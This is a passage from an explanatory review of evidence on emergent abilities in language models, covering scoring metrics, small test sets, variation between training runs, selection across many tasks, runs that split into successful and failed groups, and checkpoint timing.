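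The form of the question can matter as much as the scoring. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested ten models with 7 billion parameters on two versions of the MMLU knowledge test. In the standard version, the model sees the options and picks a letter. The other version compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full answer texts. After 210 billion tokens of training, the models averaged 26% on the standard version, where guessing would score 25%, and 37% on the other, so the standard version missed knowledge that the other detected. The team also trained one larger model, with 13 billion parameters. Its standard score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook its score on the other version. The probability that the model gave to the correct answer also jumped, so a continuous metric did not remove the jump.

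Besides the handwritten-digit experiment described in the previous section, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a cut-off, the count stayed near zero and then shot up, at least for certain cut-offs. These experiments show that a researcher can make smooth improvement look like an emergent ability, but not that the published jumps in language models arose that way.

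Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, raise a more practical objection. People usually use exact match because they care about complete answers, and a program that is nearly right may still fail to run. Switching to a smoother metric does not help them understand a steep rise in exact-match scores. The researchers therefore kept the original metric and measured it more finely.

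### Too few test questions

A test with 100 questions can only produce scores in steps of one percentage point. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on such a test 37% of the time (0.99^100). With 1,000 questions, that happens less than once in 10,000 tests.

All-or-nothing scoring makes this worse because it pushes weak models' scores towards zero. Under the independence formula, a model that gets each digit right 30% of the time has an accuracy of 0.24% on five-digit answers. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about 78% of the time and look the same on the plot as a model with no ability at the task.

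If a model gets all 100 questions on a test wrong, its true accuracy is very unlikely to be above 3%, because at 3% it would get at least one right 95% of the time. A test this small can therefore hide the first few percentage points of a rise in accuracy, which might have warned an observer, but it cannot make a score of 30% look like zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and found that all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, including the smallest. They plotted the scores on a logarithmic axis, where the curves look smooth. Berti and colleagues object that this axis hides the jump, since accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. They are right about the plot, because a logarithmic axis gives a rise from 0.1% to 1% the same height as one from 10% to 100%. Such an axis is a sensible way to check for a geometric pattern and to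 see whether the smallest models score above zero, but it doesn't make a 90-point rise any smaller. The extra questions weaken the claim that the rise was unpredictable more than the claim that it was steep.

Repeated sampling gives finer resolution than any ordinary test set. Language models can produce a different answer each time, so Hu and colleagues let a model keep trying the same question until it had given a fixed number of correct answers. They call the method PassUntil. If the model needs K attempts to produce r correct answers, then

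estimated chance of success = r / K.

They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most about 100,000 attempts. If r is 1, for example, a first correct answer on attempt 20,000 gives an estimate of 0.005%.

The team trained two series of models on different data, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the power-law formula to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of the largest. They did this once with the average score over the whole test and once with a separate curve for each question, because easy questions reach the ceiling while hard ones are still near zero. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, and Emoji Movie, a well-known example of an emergent ability, asks it to name a film from a row of emojis.

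| Task | Measured at 2.4B | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

A model with an accuracy of 0.26% would score zero on 100 questions about 77% of the time, so an ordinary test would probably have shown a flat line for Emoji Movie up to 2.4 billion parameters. PassUntil shows that the scores were already rising. The headline result, a relative error of 0.05% on HumanEval, is the best of the four question-by-question predictions, and the worst is 19% too high. All four extend the curve by a factor of only 1.6 in model size, far less than the gaps between models where the famous jumps appeared.

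PassUntil also turned up cases that the power law does not fit. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as an odd way of writing dates. On five of them, performance rose faster with model size than the power law predicts, which the team calls accelerated emergence. The rise is smooth, but a forecast from the small models would be too low. On the other three tasks, the smallest models produced no correct answer even after 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

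A common explanation for emergence is that tasks need several steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot produce the acceleration if each step follows the power law, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole answer. They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task and that the fastest-improving one takes over in larger models. A curve with two such mechanisms fits the data better, but it has more adjustable quantities, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues describe their own check of the idea as superficial.

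PassUntil works only where a blind guess has almost no chance of success. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and this noise hides the small improvements that PassUntil is meant to detect. It therefore can't be used on the multiple-choice tests behind many claims of sudden jumps. PassUntil also measures the chance that a randomly sampled answer is correct, whereas many tests take the model's most probable answer. If a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, such a test gives the same result whether the correct answer has 10% or 30%, but a further rise may soon change the result.

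Random sampling also adds noise when a test is short. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed that controls how answers are sampled. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, and varied most on two competition tests with 30 and 40 questions. One answer on the 30-question test is worth 3.3 points. Researchers can average out this noise by repeating the test, which takes little compute. Repeating the test doesn't remove variation between training runs, which takes more training to measure.

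### How much scores differ between training runs

Pythia is a public family of language models with one original training run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing those sizes to ten runs each, 50 in all. Each new run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting parameters and how the training data was shuffled into batches.

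On four tests where every size beat chance, scores at a given size were mostly close together, and larger models consistently did better. This is reassuring about scaling curves plotted from single runs. However, the plots show only the median and the middle half of the runs, which leaves out the unusual runs that could create a false jump. On four harder tests, every size scored at chance, so we can't learn from the repeated runs how much scores vary while an ability is appearing.

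Van der Wal and colleagues separately looked for unusual runs by flagging any that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found two, both among the ten runs with 410 million parameters. In each, the training loss spiked and test scores dropped. A developer who trained each size once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these runs at 410 million parameters. The curve would then have dipped at that size, and the next larger model would have seemed to improve suddenly. A careful developer might have noticed the spike in the loss and repeated the run. Statistics of the model's parameters also showed the problem, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from them.

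Runs with similar scores can answer different questions correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. For two models that spread their answers evenly over four options, this means they choose the same option on about 63% of questions. Results on a narrow skill can therefore vary between runs even when the average over a broad test is stable.

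*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports results for nine PolyPythias variants with 160 million parameters on a task with two possible answers, where models fall below chance for part of their training. All nine runs showed this dip, but its depth depended on the seed. Accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%, and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% in the seven runs with individually listed results.

Madaan and colleagues provide the best numbers for larger models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting parameters. The standard deviation of scores across runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints, was usually below one percentage point.

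| Test | Number of questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 points |
| MMLU, standard version | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points |

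The tests with the fewest questions have the largest spreads, so some of the apparent variation between runs comes from the coarseness of the test. Continuous metrics were steadier than discrete ones in every case where the team compared them. On HumanEval, the average score was about 7 times the spread between runs when they counted correct programs, and 124 times when they used the probability of the correct solution. The spread would probably have been somewhat larger if they had also varied the order of the data.

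It is unclear how far these results carry over to the largest models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each model size. Early in training, as the models began to use context, runs with different seeds grew less alike even as they all improved. Later, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, but runs of the smallest never did. This suggests that bigger models depend less on the seed. However, the largest model tested had 410 million parameters, and similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar scores on a difficult task.

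### The difference between two runs

A jump is a difference between two scores, and each score has its own run-to-run variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and the two runs are independent, the difference has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. On COPA, where σ is 2.15 points, the standard deviation of the difference is 3.0 points.

Ordinary variation of this size cannot explain the most famous jumps. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by 72 points between its two largest models, 24 times the standard deviation of a difference on COPA. But such variation could explain small effects, and experiments on training methods show how easily a single comparison can mislead.

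*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, August 2026) retested a method that trains a model briefly on an artificial language of nested brackets before giving it real text. An earlier study had reported that this saved 33% of the training tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, but that figure came from one run. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained their models three times per setup, in six natural languages, and measured how many tokens the method saved or wasted. Of the 48 setups in the results table for the smallest models, all three runs saved tokens in 20 and all three wasted tokens in 6. In the other 22, the method saved tokens with one seed and wasted them with another.

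If the method had no effect and every run were a coin toss, about 36 of the 48 setups should have given mixed results. Only 22 did, so the method probably helps in some setups. In English, all three runs gained in seven out of eight setups. But a team with one run per setup could easily have reported a gain or a loss that the next seed would reverse. The results look more erratic because the study measures saved tokens rather than accuracy on tasks. Late in training the loss falls very slowly, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large number of tokens.

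*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the same method on larger models, with 3 billion parameters, and found much more stable results. Across three seeds, the average score over many tests rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. An average over many tests varies less between seeds than the score on any one test, but claims of emergence nearly always concern a single task.

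Detecting a smaller effect takes many more runs, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned existing models to reason in Greek, estimates that confirming a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per method, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40.

### Picking the largest jump from many tasks

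So far, the calculation has been about one task chosen in advance. Researchers who look for emergent abilities usually test many tasks and report those with the most striking curves. Suppose two models take 200 independent tests and have the same underlying ability on all of them. If scores vary between runs in a bell curve, the chance of a difference of at least three standard deviations on any given test is 0.27%. The chance of seeing such a difference on at least one test is

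1 − 0.9973^200 = 42%.

If only improvements count, the chance of at least one false improvement among the 200 tests is 24% with a threshold of three standard deviations of the difference between two runs. Mistakenly using three standard deviations of single runs lowers the threshold to 2.1 standard deviations of the difference, which would produce on average about seven false differences, in either direction, among the 200 tests.

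Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same concern about BIG-Bench, which offers many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families multiply to roughly 88,000. If those combinations were independent and each compared two models from the same family, chance alone would produce more than 200 differences of at least three standard deviations.

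Scores on different tasks and metrics are far from independent, because every task tests the same models and different metrics score the same answers. A training run that goes wrong, like the two in PolyPythias, can lower many scores at once. This makes it less likely that at least one false jump appears, but when one does, others tend to appear with it. Jumps on several tasks between the same two models are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because one unlucky run could cause them all.

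Correcting for selection requires only a moderately stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false difference among 200 tests below 5%, a difference must exceed about 3.7 standard deviations, or 5.2 times the spread of single runs. That is 11 points on COPA and about one on HellaSwag. Many published jumps are far larger. Wei's team also labelled 67 of 210 tasks as emergent, whereas fewer than one false difference would be expected in 200 tests at this threshold. Selection can explain a modest rise on an isolated task, but not the whole list.

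These thresholds depend on repeated runs scattering in a bell curve around one typical score. If half of all runs learned a task and scored 85%, while the other half failed and scored 5%, the standard deviation between runs would be 40 points, nearly twenty times the largest spread that Madaan and colleagues measured. Two single runs would then differ by 80 points half the time.

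## Can repeated runs split into those that learn a task and those that do not?

On some tasks, repeated runs do split into those that learn the task and those that do not, at least in small models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. At many model sizes, the scores on their tasks formed a low cluster and a high cluster, with few runs in between. The revised version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, argues that many apparent jumps come from a gradual rise, as models get larger, in the share of runs that learn the task.

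### How a gradual success rate produces a jump

If a share q of the runs at one size learn the task, the average score over many runs is

mean = q × (success score) + (1 − q) × (failure score).

Suppose that successful runs score 85% and failed runs 5%, and that q rises from 0 to 1 over five model sizes.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
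| Mean score | 5% | 21% | 37% | 61% | 85% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Single-run curve A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| Single-run curve B | 5% | 85% | 5% | 85% | 85% |

The mean never rises by more than 24 points from one size to the next. But a team that trains one model per size cannot measure the mean, and its curve must jump 80 points between two sizes. Curve A, which looks like a textbook emergent ability, is the most likely result at 34%. Curve B has a probability of 8%. Of the possible single-run curves, 24% drop at least once, so a score that drops at a larger size and then recovers is a reason to suspect that the runs split into two groups.

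Reporting the median of a few models per size does not solve the problem, because the median also jumps once q passes one half. The PolyPythias plots could also hide a group of less than a quarter of the runs. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help either because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, one seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes.

### Counting and adding

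Zhao and colleagues' two largest experiments tested whether networks could handle longer sequences than they had seen in training. In the counting task, the network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. To make addition easier, the researchers had the networks write the answer starting from the last digit and labeled each digit with its position.

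The team varied width and depth separately. Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and depth is the number of layers, which process the text one after another. Each network had one attention head for every 64 units of width. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.

| Task | Widths tested | Depths tested | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|
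| Counting | 64, 128, 256, 384, 512, 640, 768, 1,024 (with 4 layers) | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 layers (at width 512) | 250 |
| Addition | 64, 128, 256, 384, 512, 640, 768 (with 6 layers) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 layers (at width 512) | 200 |

The largest of these has about 50 million parameters by a common estimate, 12 × layers × width². Each run took at most two hours for counting and six for addition on a single graphics chip, which is why the team could do so many.

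On addition, every run failed at the smallest sizes, and at larger sizes the runs split into two groups. As size increased further, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above 20%. The share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except between two and three layers. Each score came from 64,000 sums, so its sampling error was at most about 0.2 points, and a shortage of test questions cannot explain the two groups.

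The team also plotted the counting results as if each seed were a separate study with one run per size. They picked the seeds with the highest breakthroughness and the highest linearity, the two BIG-Bench measures described earlier. With seed 93 the score jumped between two neighbouring sizes, and with seed 205 it rose almost in a straight line. A steady rise is possible when every run falls in the high group, because scores within that group also improve with size. These two seeds are the extremes of 250, so they show how much single-run curves can differ but not how often they differ this much.

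### The size at which success becomes possible

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two changes that look like one on a curve drawn from single runs. At one model size, some runs begin to succeed, and at a larger size, successful runs outnumber failed ones. The most common score jumps only at that larger size.

To locate the earlier change, they measured how far the scores at each size were from those at the largest size. Their measure, the Wasserstein-2 distance, sorts both sets of scores, pairs lowest with lowest and so on up to the highest, and takes

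distance = √(average of the squared differences within pairs).

If every run at the largest size scored 100%, and a share q of runs at a smaller size did too while the rest scored 0%, the distance would be √(1 − q). As q rose from 0 to 20%, the distance would fall only from 1 to 0.89, but as q rose from 80% to 100%, it would fall from 0.45 to 0. A steep drop at small sizes is therefore good evidence that many runs began to succeed at about the same size. On addition, the team found such a drop when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads. The new successes formed a separate high-scoring cluster straight away, with no middle group gradually improving.

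The team interprets this point as the minimum capacity for the task. The counting results support this interpretation. One-layer networks of every width were nearly perfect on sequences of 30 numbers, but all of them failed on sequences of 60.

In these experiments, a run can succeed only if the model reaches a fixed threshold size, and even then success depends on chance. A team that trained one model at each size would usually overestimate the threshold. In the example with five sizes, success becomes possible at size 2, but a single run there fails 80% of the time.

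As with larger models, gaps between the sizes tested weaken the evidence for a sudden threshold. Going from one attention head to two doubled the width and roughly quadrupled the number of parameters, so the success rate may have risen gradually between those sizes. The step from two layers to three is better evidence, because it adds only about 50% more parameters and there is no intermediate number of layers to test. The lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* says that the switch "isn't really sudden at all", which is too strong, since the paper's abstract allows for an abrupt change at a capacity threshold.

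### Why the average can fall as models grow

The success rate can fall as models get larger. For four-layer models on the counting task, the mean score followed a U-shaped curve, with a dip at intermediate widths. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded. The average score of successful runs, defined here as those above 50%, kept rising throughout.

If the failure score stays the same, the change in the mean between two sizes is

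change in mean = (change in q) × (old success score − failure score) + (new q) × (change in success score).

Suppose that from one model size to the next, the share of runs that learn a task falls from 80% to 50%, while the average score of those runs rises from 80% to 90%. Failed runs score 5% at both sizes. The mean score across all runs then drops from 65% to 47.5%, because the lower success rate subtracts 22.5 points and the better scores of successful runs add 5. Someone with a single run at each size could see a gain of 10 points or a drop of 75.

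A cut-off at 50% can exaggerate the improvement among successful runs. If a run slips from 55% to 45%, it leaves the group and the average of the remaining runs goes up. This matters little when the runs split cleanly, because hardly any score near the cut-off. The cause of the falling success rate is less clear. The counting networks all used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and wider networks often need a smaller one. A poorly suited learning rate could have made some widths less reliable, although the recovery at the largest widths doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation.

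Zhao and colleagues compare their result with PaLM's U-shaped curves on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. A changing success rate could also produce those curves. But PaLM had only one run per size, so its scores cannot distinguish this explanation from the proposal that medium-sized models solve an easier distractor task.

### Could the scoring rule create the two groups?

Both tasks used exact match, so a small difference in the error rate per digit becomes a large difference in score on 40-digit answers. This can split runs into two groups by score even when their error rates show no such split. Suppose that the error rate per digit varies between runs from 0.01% to 100%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 36% of the runs would then score above 90% on whole answers and 31% below 10%, leaving only a third between 10% and 90%.

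To check for this, Zhao and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the networks gave to the correct tokens. Averaging over all tokens would hide rare errors, so they took the least likely correct token in each answer:

score = average over test answers of the lowest probability given to any correct token.

This score changes continuously as a network improves. In the invented example, the probability of a correct digit would be above 90% in three quarters of the runs, with no second cluster at the bottom. In the real experiments, the runs still split into two groups, particularly on addition. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out. Even in the counting setup with the clearest split, where about a quarter of runs failed, the failures formed only a broad bump in the plot of the loss. The scoring rule therefore sharpened the split in counting but did not create the one in addition.

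### Two rules for forming a question

In another experiment, the networks that failed had learned the wrong rule. The task was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, also produces every question in the training data. But it gives the wrong result for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which it turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On a test of such sentences, a network that follows the English rule scores 100% and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

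Zhao and colleagues trained networks with three to six layers, using 80 runs per setup. The training data also contained statements that the networks only had to copy, and the team varied how many of these had the nested structure that favours the English rule. When nested sentences made up 10% of the mixture, the mean score jumped from near 0% to 80%. The individual runs split, with some at 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements were nested, some runs learned the simpler rule.

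This result fits two groups of runs better than a success rate that rises gradually. No run can score above 100%, so a mean of 80% means that at least 80% of the runs succeeded. The success rate must have jumped from almost nothing to at least 80% between neighbouring mixtures. Testing more mixtures with less than 10% nested sentences might reveal a smoother rise.

Model size had a different effect. With 90% nested sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored 0%. A team that trained one network at each depth would probably report an improvement from about 70% to 100%, but with an unlucky seed it would report that the extra layers had destroyed the ability.

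The team also used Hartigan's dip test to check whether the split was statistically significant. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best matches the data. The dip is the largest difference, at any score, between the share of runs at or below that score and the share that the single-peaked distribution would give. For two tight, widely separated groups, the dip is half the smaller group's share, so it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.05 if one run in ten fails. The p-value is the chance that an equally large sample from a single-peaked distribution would have a dip at least this big. Statisticians usually calculate the p-value with a flat distribution, the single-peaked shape most easily mistaken for two groups.

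The split in question formation was significant, and it remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. A significant dip is evidence of more than one peak, but it doesn't show how many there are or what caused them. The test can also miss a small group. If 10% of runs fail, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no failed runs.

### Language models with a partial reset

Pretraining a useful language model dozens of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two finished models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In each copy, they reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output head to new random values. The output head turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of English news and practice questions for the MMLU knowledge test. The practice questions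 made up 5%, 10% or more than 20% of the mixture. They did 80 runs per mixture with the smaller model and 20 with the larger one.

The MMLU results again formed clusters, which were clearer in loss than in accuracy. With 5% practice questions, the weak runs all had similarly low accuracy, but their losses fell into several groups. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model formed two groups in accuracy and several in loss. Twenty runs are weak evidence of clusters, because a smoothed plot of 20 scores can easily show bumps that would not appear in another 20.

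The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 small-model runs had a single, nearly symmetrical peak. A general breakdown in training, like the one in two of the PolyPythias runs, is therefore unlikely to have caused the MMLU clusters. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the split.

These experiments are much closer to real language models than the counting networks are, but they leave out most of pretraining. All copies of a model shared layers from a single pretraining run, so the experiments would miss any differences in the internal skills that separate pretraining runs build. They may also add variation that normal training lacks, because a randomly initialized layer on top of trained ones has to learn to use them in a short time. The team trained until validation scores settled, but some weak runs might still have caught up later.

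The two model sizes do not form a proper scaling curve either, because the 0.5-billion model went through its data twice and the 1.5-billion model five times. Any difference between them could come from the longer training. The experiment does cleanly vary the share of practice questions.

The split among the Qwen runs may reflect how well each run relearned to answer with a letter, rather than a difference in knowledge. A model can favor the right answer to an MMLU question when full answers are compared and still fail to pick the right letter, as the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues themselves attribute the sudden rises on MMLU to this formatting skill. The problem seems to fade with enough training, since scores on the letter and full-answer versions had a correlation of 0.92 among 70 finished models that Madaan's team compared. Comparing full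 answers in the same Qwen runs would have helped to distinguish a split in formatting skill from a split in knowledge.

### Models pretrained from scratch

The closest work to an independent replication is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They examined ten pretraining runs at each of five Pythia sizes and found that success rates on simple tasks, such as repeating a sequence, rose with size. These models learned from ordinary text without any reset. But each test was a single prompt that a model either completed correctly or did not, so the results had to fall into two groups, and they are stronger evidence for a rising success rate than for a gap in underlying skill. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that the tasks were elementary and that all their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

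Above that size, the evidence shows how much runs vary but not whether they form groups. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, across eight seeds. Accuracy on several tests varied greatly between seeds, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order, though HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. Eight runs could reveal an even split but would often miss a group that makes up only a tenth of runs.

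Zhao and colleagues cite the ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan's team as evidence that scores on unfamiliar tasks can vary widely even in larger models. Those runs support the claim only weakly, because their scores on most tests differed by less than a percentage point. However, such broad tests may not reveal a split between runs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and less reliably on words that carry content than on grammatical words. A skill that depends on rare material could vary more between runs than an average over thousands of questions.

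Published scores from large models offer only limited evidence. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on two-digit addition, which seems to fall between clear failure and clear success. This is some evidence against a clean split on that task, but a successful run need not score near 100%, since the average score of successful runs in Zhao's addition experiment also rose with model size.

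The MMLU scores of the 7-billion-parameter models come closest to a direct check. After 210 billion tokens, the ten runs averaged 25.9% on the letter version, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. With a spread that small, no run could have scored above about 27%, so none had learned the task. The true success rate at that stage could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate all ten runs would fail 5% of the time. Madaan's team ran the 13-billion-parameter model, whose MMLU score did jump, only once, so nobody knows whether a different seed would have produced the same jump, a later one or none.

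## Does a capability appear gradually or suddenly within one training run?

Whether a capability appears gradually or suddenly depends largely on how narrow the test is. A model can go from failing a single prompt to succeeding within a short stretch of training, while its average score over thousands of questions tends to climb gradually. Researchers track these changes by testing checkpoints saved during training, which leaves gaps between training times just as testing a few models leaves gaps between model sizes.

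### Gaps between checkpoints

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, of each model. They saved one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens and the whole run covers about 300 billion.

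| Neighbouring checkpoints | Tokens between them | Growth in training so far |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 512 and 1,000 | 1.0 billion | 1.95-fold |
| Steps 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.1 billion | 2-fold |
| Steps 10,000 and 11,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.1-fold |
| Steps 142,000 and 143,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.007-fold |

For a model of fixed size, training compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. From step 1 onwards, compute at most doubles between consecutive checkpoints in this schedule, whereas it grew 14-fold between the two largest GPT-3 models. Most model families offer far fewer checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each family and found one for GPT-3, two for Meta's OPT and eight for BLOOM.

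Researchers can also widen the gaps by skipping checkpoints to save effort. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the accuracy of their PolyPythias runs at step 3,000 and then only every 10,000 steps, which leaves a 4.3-fold gap between steps 3,000 and 13,000. A skill that appeared suddenly at step 5,000 would look the same on their plots as one that grew steadily across the gap.

### How fifty runs learned to copy

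Baherwani and colleagues used the full schedule to find out when each of the fifty PolyPythias runs learned a task. In their repetition task, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last token. A model succeeds if 9 is its most probable next token. If p_t(y) is the probability that the checkpoint at step t gives to token y after this prompt, then

point of emergence = the smallest t at which the correct token has the highest p_t(y).

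The team used a binary search to find this point. If the final checkpoint succeeded, they tested one in the middle of the run. If that one also succeeded, they searched the earlier half, and otherwise the later half, and they kept halving the range until they found the first successful checkpoint. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. The search works only if a model never loses the ability once it has it, which the team checked. They estimated the point as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so after step 1,000 the estimate can be wrong by up to 500 steps.

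All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned the task, as did all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned it. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Similar patterns appeared on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name at the end of a sentence about two people.

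The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. But the checkpoints only set an upper limit on how long the change took. If it happened between steps 20,000 and 21,000, it took at most 5% more training, which is sudden for most purposes. If it happened between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the amount of training could have doubled during the change. In either case, the probability could have risen smoothly over several hundred steps.

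The team then looked for the internal change behind the new ability. An attention head's pattern is the set of weights it gives to earlier tokens. The researchers ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded every head's pattern. They inserted these patterns into the preceding checkpoint, one head at a time, and left its other parameters alone. Inserting together the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the correct answer gave the earlier checkpoint most of the new ability. Two of the heads had complementary roles, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token the model should copy.

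This is good evidence that the missing attention patterns limited the earlier checkpoint. But some of the improvement comes from the method, because the team chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt. The experiment also can't show how quickly the patterns formed between the two checkpoints.

The same model learned different prompts of the copying task at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. Seven of the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model solved every prompt, though all ten solved the main one. The team compared the important heads across prompts in those seven runs and found an average overlap of 23%, against 5% expected by chance, so the prompts seem to share part of a mechanism.

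Closer checkpoints would narrow down when a capability appears, and they are practical in short runs. In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues tested models with 160 million parameters every ten steps, or about 21 million tokens. They stopped after 5,000 steps, before any of these models had learned to copy.

### How random timing creates a jump between sizes

If runs learn a task suddenly but at random times, a comparison of final checkpoints shows only which runs learned it before training ended. Suppose that the median learning time falls by 20% each time the model doubles in size. Suppose also that about two thirds of runs at each size learn the task between 0.74 and 1.35 times the median. If the logarithm of the learning time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

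success rate = Φ(ln(T / m) / σ),

where T is the last step of training, m is the median learning time and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The spread in this example corresponds to σ = 0.3.

| Relative model size | Median learning time | Success rate if training ends at step 143,000 | Success rate if it ends at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 steps | 13% | 1% |
| 2 | 160,000 steps | 35% | 6% |
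| 4 | 128,000 steps | 64% | 21% |
| 8 | 102,400 steps | 87% | 47% |
| 16 | 81,920 steps | 97% | 75% |

The size 4 model tends to learn only a little sooner than the size 2 model, with no special change between the two sizes. But a team that trains each model once for 143,000 steps has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. With 100,000 steps, the success rate passes 50% at a larger model size, so the apparent threshold depends on when training stops.

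The spread of learning times also determines how sharply the average curve rises. With σ = 0.3, the model must grow about 11-fold to raise the success rate from 10% to 90%. If σ were 0.1, so that two thirds of runs learned the task within about 10% of the median time, a 2.2-fold increase would be enough. With no spread, the task would have a fixed size threshold. Tasks can fall anywhere between such a threshold and pure luck, and repeated runs with frequent checkpoints can show where a given task lies.

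The Pythia runs all end at step 143,000, so we can't tell whether the models that failed to learn copying would have learned it later. More training might not have helped the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on their tests dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size below 410 million parameters, and dropped most in the smallest models.

### Larger models and the loss threshold

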